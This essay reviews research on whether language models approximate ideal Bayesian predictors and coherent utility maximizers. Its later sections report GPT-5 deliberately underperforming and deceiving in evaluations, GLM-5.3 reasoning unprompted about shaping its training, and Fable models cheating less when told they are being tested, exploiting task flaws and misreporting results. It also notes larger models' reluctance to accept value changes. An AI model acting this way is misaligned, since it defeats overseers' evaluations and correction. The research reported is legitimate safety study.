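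If the sequences come from random programs instead, the ideal result is the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs for a small universal computer with seven instructions, and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They then trained five types of network, in three sizes, to predict the output one symbol at a time.

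Nobody can compute the universal prior, so the researchers could only compare the networks with a loose upper limit on its loss. All the networks had losses below this limit, and larger ones generally predicted better. The researchers could make an exact comparison on a simpler kind of data, in which the next digit depends on a varying number of recent digits, because a known algorithm makes the best Bayesian predictions for it. On sequences of 256 digits, the length used in training, larger Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) came closer to the algorithm's performance, and the largest matched it. On sequences of 1,024 digits, all the Transformers failed, although an older type of network, the LSTM, did better.

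### What a small gap can cost

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much of the ideal's guarantee remains when a predictor only approximates it. If the predictor's average log loss in training exceeds the ideal mixture's by η, then in a world with prior weight w, its total squared error can exceed the mixture's by an amount of order η/w, which is very large if w is small.

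For example, suppose the mixture gives some opening string of digits a probability of one in a million, but one rare world always produces it. Suppose also that a predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it treats the next 10,000 digits as coin flips. This raises its average loss by at most 0.01 bits, because the opening hardly ever occurs in training. In the rare world, however, its total squared error is at least 5,000. The mixture's total there is at most about 14 if that world has a prior weight of one in a million.

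Averaged over all worlds by their prior weights, the extra error is only of order η. Li and Teng think this helps explain why models do well on benchmarks but poorly in rare situations. They also prove an intermediate result for cases where no world is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. The limit on the average error then grows in proportion to log C + Cη. Developers can therefore protect an important but rare kind of task by adding more examples of it to the training data. The result is less reassuring when a maximizer searches for inputs that the predictor gets wrong, because the search can make very rare situations common.

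Putnam argued that every computable predictor fails forever on some computable sequence. It follows that none can keep η finite for the universal prior on sequences of unlimited length. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a similar conclusion from Sterkenburg (2018), that no computable approximation can have any of the universal prior's optimality properties. Li and Teng's limits can therefore apply to a real network only up to a fixed sequence length, or only for a narrower mixture.

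### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Language models learn from examples in their prompts without changing their parameters, and many researchers have suggested that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property, under which a predictor's probabilities should not drift, on average, when it adds its own predictions to the data.

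Suppose a predictor uses Laplace's rule after five heads in eight flips, which gives heads a probability of 0.6. An imagined head would raise that probability to 7/11, and an imagined tail would lower it to 6/11. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these average exactly 0.6. A predictor that reacted too strongly to heads might move to 0.70 after a head and 0.55 after a tail. These average 0.64, so its probability of heads would rise on average without any new evidence.

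In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found violations of this property. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as a Bayesian's should. They concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the test assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was changing over time could also expect 0.64 for a later flip. The violations do show that the models were not the simple Bayesian learners that the problem called for. The models are now old, so we can't tell from this result whether newer ones come closer.

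### Whether training favours short programs

The faults of the universal prior carry over to a trained network only if the network weights hypotheses in a similar way. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, but training could strengthen or weaken this tendency. Their own networks did worse on the output of longer programs, as the universal prior would. However, any particular long program was also rarer in the training data, so we can't tell how much of this effect came from the networks themselves.

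Networks also do a fixed amount of computation for each symbol, a limit the universal prior lacks. Imitating a program that runs for 1,000 steps might take 1,000 layers, although Transformers can find shortcuts, and a model that writes out its reasoning gets more steps. Even a short program that simulates a universe until life evolves runs for far too many steps for a network to imitate. This makes the original form of Christiano's argument about malign hypotheses unlikely to apply to today's networks, but it doesn't count against the version in which a predictor reasons about simulators without running them.

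Other faults can arise with much less computation. The dogmatic prior, and the theorem that staying close to an imitator constrains a maximizer only loosely, require only a hypothesis that agrees with the data until some event and then departs from them. Such a hypothesis can be both short and fast to compute. The result in which a teacher learned to say nothing while staying close to Mixtral is at least consistent with a network having this weakness.

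Choosing the training data can also amount to choosing a universal machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, drawing programs from a different distribution gives the universal prior of some other machine. They used this freedom to get 137 times as many interesting programs. Leike and Hutter used the same freedom to build the dogmatic prior, so even if an agent's training data are guaranteed to come from a "universal" source, we can infer little about whether it will behave well.

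### Choices that fit a utility function

Evidence about models' preferences comes mostly from asking them to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question with the options in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the statistical model predicts that the language model will choose the first 84% of the time.

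The fit was better in larger models. If the choices were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The utilities that larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The simplest money pumps need a cycle, so few could be built from these models' stated preferences.

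The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of it, but the models had to answer "A" or "B". Someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album would also pick one if forced to. To detect a gap in a model's preferences, a researcher would need to improve one option slightly and see whether that settled the choice.

Some results moved away from the ideal. When the models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, hyperbolic discounting described the larger models' choices better than the constant discount factor used for AIXI. A hyperbolic curve might, for example, divide a reward's value by 1 + 0.2t for a delay of t months. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in a month, which is worth only $958 to it. But it prefers $1,150 in 13 months, worth $319 to it now, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $294. If it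 applies the same curve a year later, it will switch to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it each time it makes such a switch.

The findings on power were also mixed. The models' utilities were moderately correlated with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI, but this correlation did not grow with capability. More capable models tended to be more averse to coercive power. They were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, as one would expect of a maximizer, though Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist such changes.

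### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That rate is modest for a maximizer, and the test recorded only what the models said they would do.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the rest, which confirms that stated choices are highly consistent. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the winner's sponsor would fund a particular outcome. A panel of other language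 models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often the first version won, excluding ties | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal for greater effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
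| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | – |

The models could evidently produce better work, but offering them an outcome they preferred did not make them do so. They did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the stakes altogether. A maximizer would ignore a prize it didn't believe in, and a model has good reason to doubt that its essay will save any lives, but such doubt would not by itself explain the worse work. The models may have learned to avoid helping with harm without weighing outcomes more generally.

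Even a model's stated judgments can become inconsistent when the form of the question changes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. The models estimated the most the user would pay for one item, and the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. No single utility function in dollars fitted both kinds of answer, even after the researchers averaged out random variation.

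Suppose a model estimates that one hotel room is worth $200 to a user and another is worth $150, but when comparing them directly, it estimates a difference of $80. An agent that traded on these estimates might pay $80 to swap the second room for the first, then sell the first for $200 and buy the second back for $150. It would end up with its original room and $30 less. These estimates concern a user's preferences, so they don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' findings about models' own preferences. But they show that an assistant could be exploited when acting for its user.

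*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also distinguishes what models say they prefer from what they choose when a choice appears to be real. It cites other 2026 research that found only moderate coherence in models' choices. Larger models therefore come closer to the ideal in their answers to forced-choice questions, but there is much less evidence that they do so in their actions.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

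Averaging over many answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can reveal a stable preference behind noisy choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) models the noise alongside a utility function, allowing for mistakes that are more likely when options are close in value and for occasional choices made completely at random. But if a language model controls a power station, the noise in its choices may matter as much as the preference behind them.

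*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the noise directly. It splits a model's error into bias, which is consistent from one attempt to the next, and variance, which isn't. It defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. If one archer's arrows land 4 or 6 centimetres to the right of the target equally often, and another's land 5 centimetres to the left or right equally often, their average squared errors are 26 and 25. Bias accounts for 25 of the first archer's 26 and variance for the remaining 1, so that archer's incoherence is about 4%. The second archer's error is all variance, so the incoherence is 100%.

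The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain the increase. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, although about as accurate.

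Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained Transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

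A model can improve while becoming more incoherent in this sense. If bias contributes 25 to the error and variance another 25, incoherence is 50%. A better model might reduce these to 1 and 4, which cuts the total error by 90% but raises incoherence to 80%. Larger models can therefore be more successful, and more reliable in absolute terms, even though a larger share of their remaining errors is random.

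Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that very few possible systems of this kind optimize anything. This argument has the same weakness as those that count reward functions, because training doesn't pick a system at random. Variance may also be easier to reduce than they fear. Averaging several answers reduced it in inverse proportion to their number, although an agent can't average over actions it can take only once.

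The study's main limitation is that its tasks had known right answers and training objectives the researchers considered sensible. If developers reward the wrong thing, the model will make a consistent error that greater capability won't remove. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that badly specified goals deserve more attention. Their measurements are therefore compatible with the argument that an advanced agent would take control of its reward.

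### Behaviour that looks like maximizing

Since any behaviour maximizes some utility function, a useful test has to measure how much a goal helps to explain what a system does. An early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), compared how likely a policy was to come from optimizing a random reward function with how likely it was to come from picking actions at random. In small artificial worlds, the policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to keep moving and to reach more states. With a language model, the method could only distinguish versions that the researchers had fine-tuned differently, which is little evidence of whether the model had goals.

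Most evidence about language models instead comes from looking for particular behaviours that a maximizer would show. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described several in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. But the goals in its instructions strongly affected how often it deceived people. As in the shutdown experiments, the model was partly pursuing an aim that someone had just given it.

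A finding from October 2026 is harder to explain in this way. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), also from Apollo Research, reports that in transcripts of standard tests, the model occasionally reasoned that its outputs might be used for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

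AIXI could not reason like this about itself, so in this respect GLM-5.3 is closer to an embedded agent like Emmy. A maximizer that understood its own training would have a reason to protect its goals from change, just as it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Højmark and Newman warn that such reasoning could lead a misaligned model to behave well until training ended. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted.

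The transcripts show that a current model can reason this way without being asked, but not that it has a lasting goal of its own or would protect a goal its developers opposed. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model got into the habit of working out what would earn reward. OpenAI has described similar habits in one of its models. By the end of such training, that model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about its situation that researchers could not tell whether it believed it was being tested. If Højmark and Newman are right, GLM-5.3's concern for its future behaviour may be a by-product of seeking reward. To find out, researchers would need to look for the reasoning throughout training, as Højmark and Newman recommend.

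A small experiment from November 2026 suggests how greater capability might change such behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

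An agent that chose its actions by their consequences might well behave better when it knew someone was measuring its behaviour, but so might a model that had only learned to associate such tests with good conduct. The results are very tentative and come from a single task. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task and misreported the numbers in its own code. The newer model was better at responding to signs of a test, which helps it pass tests but doesn't show that it is any closer to maximizing a stable utility function.
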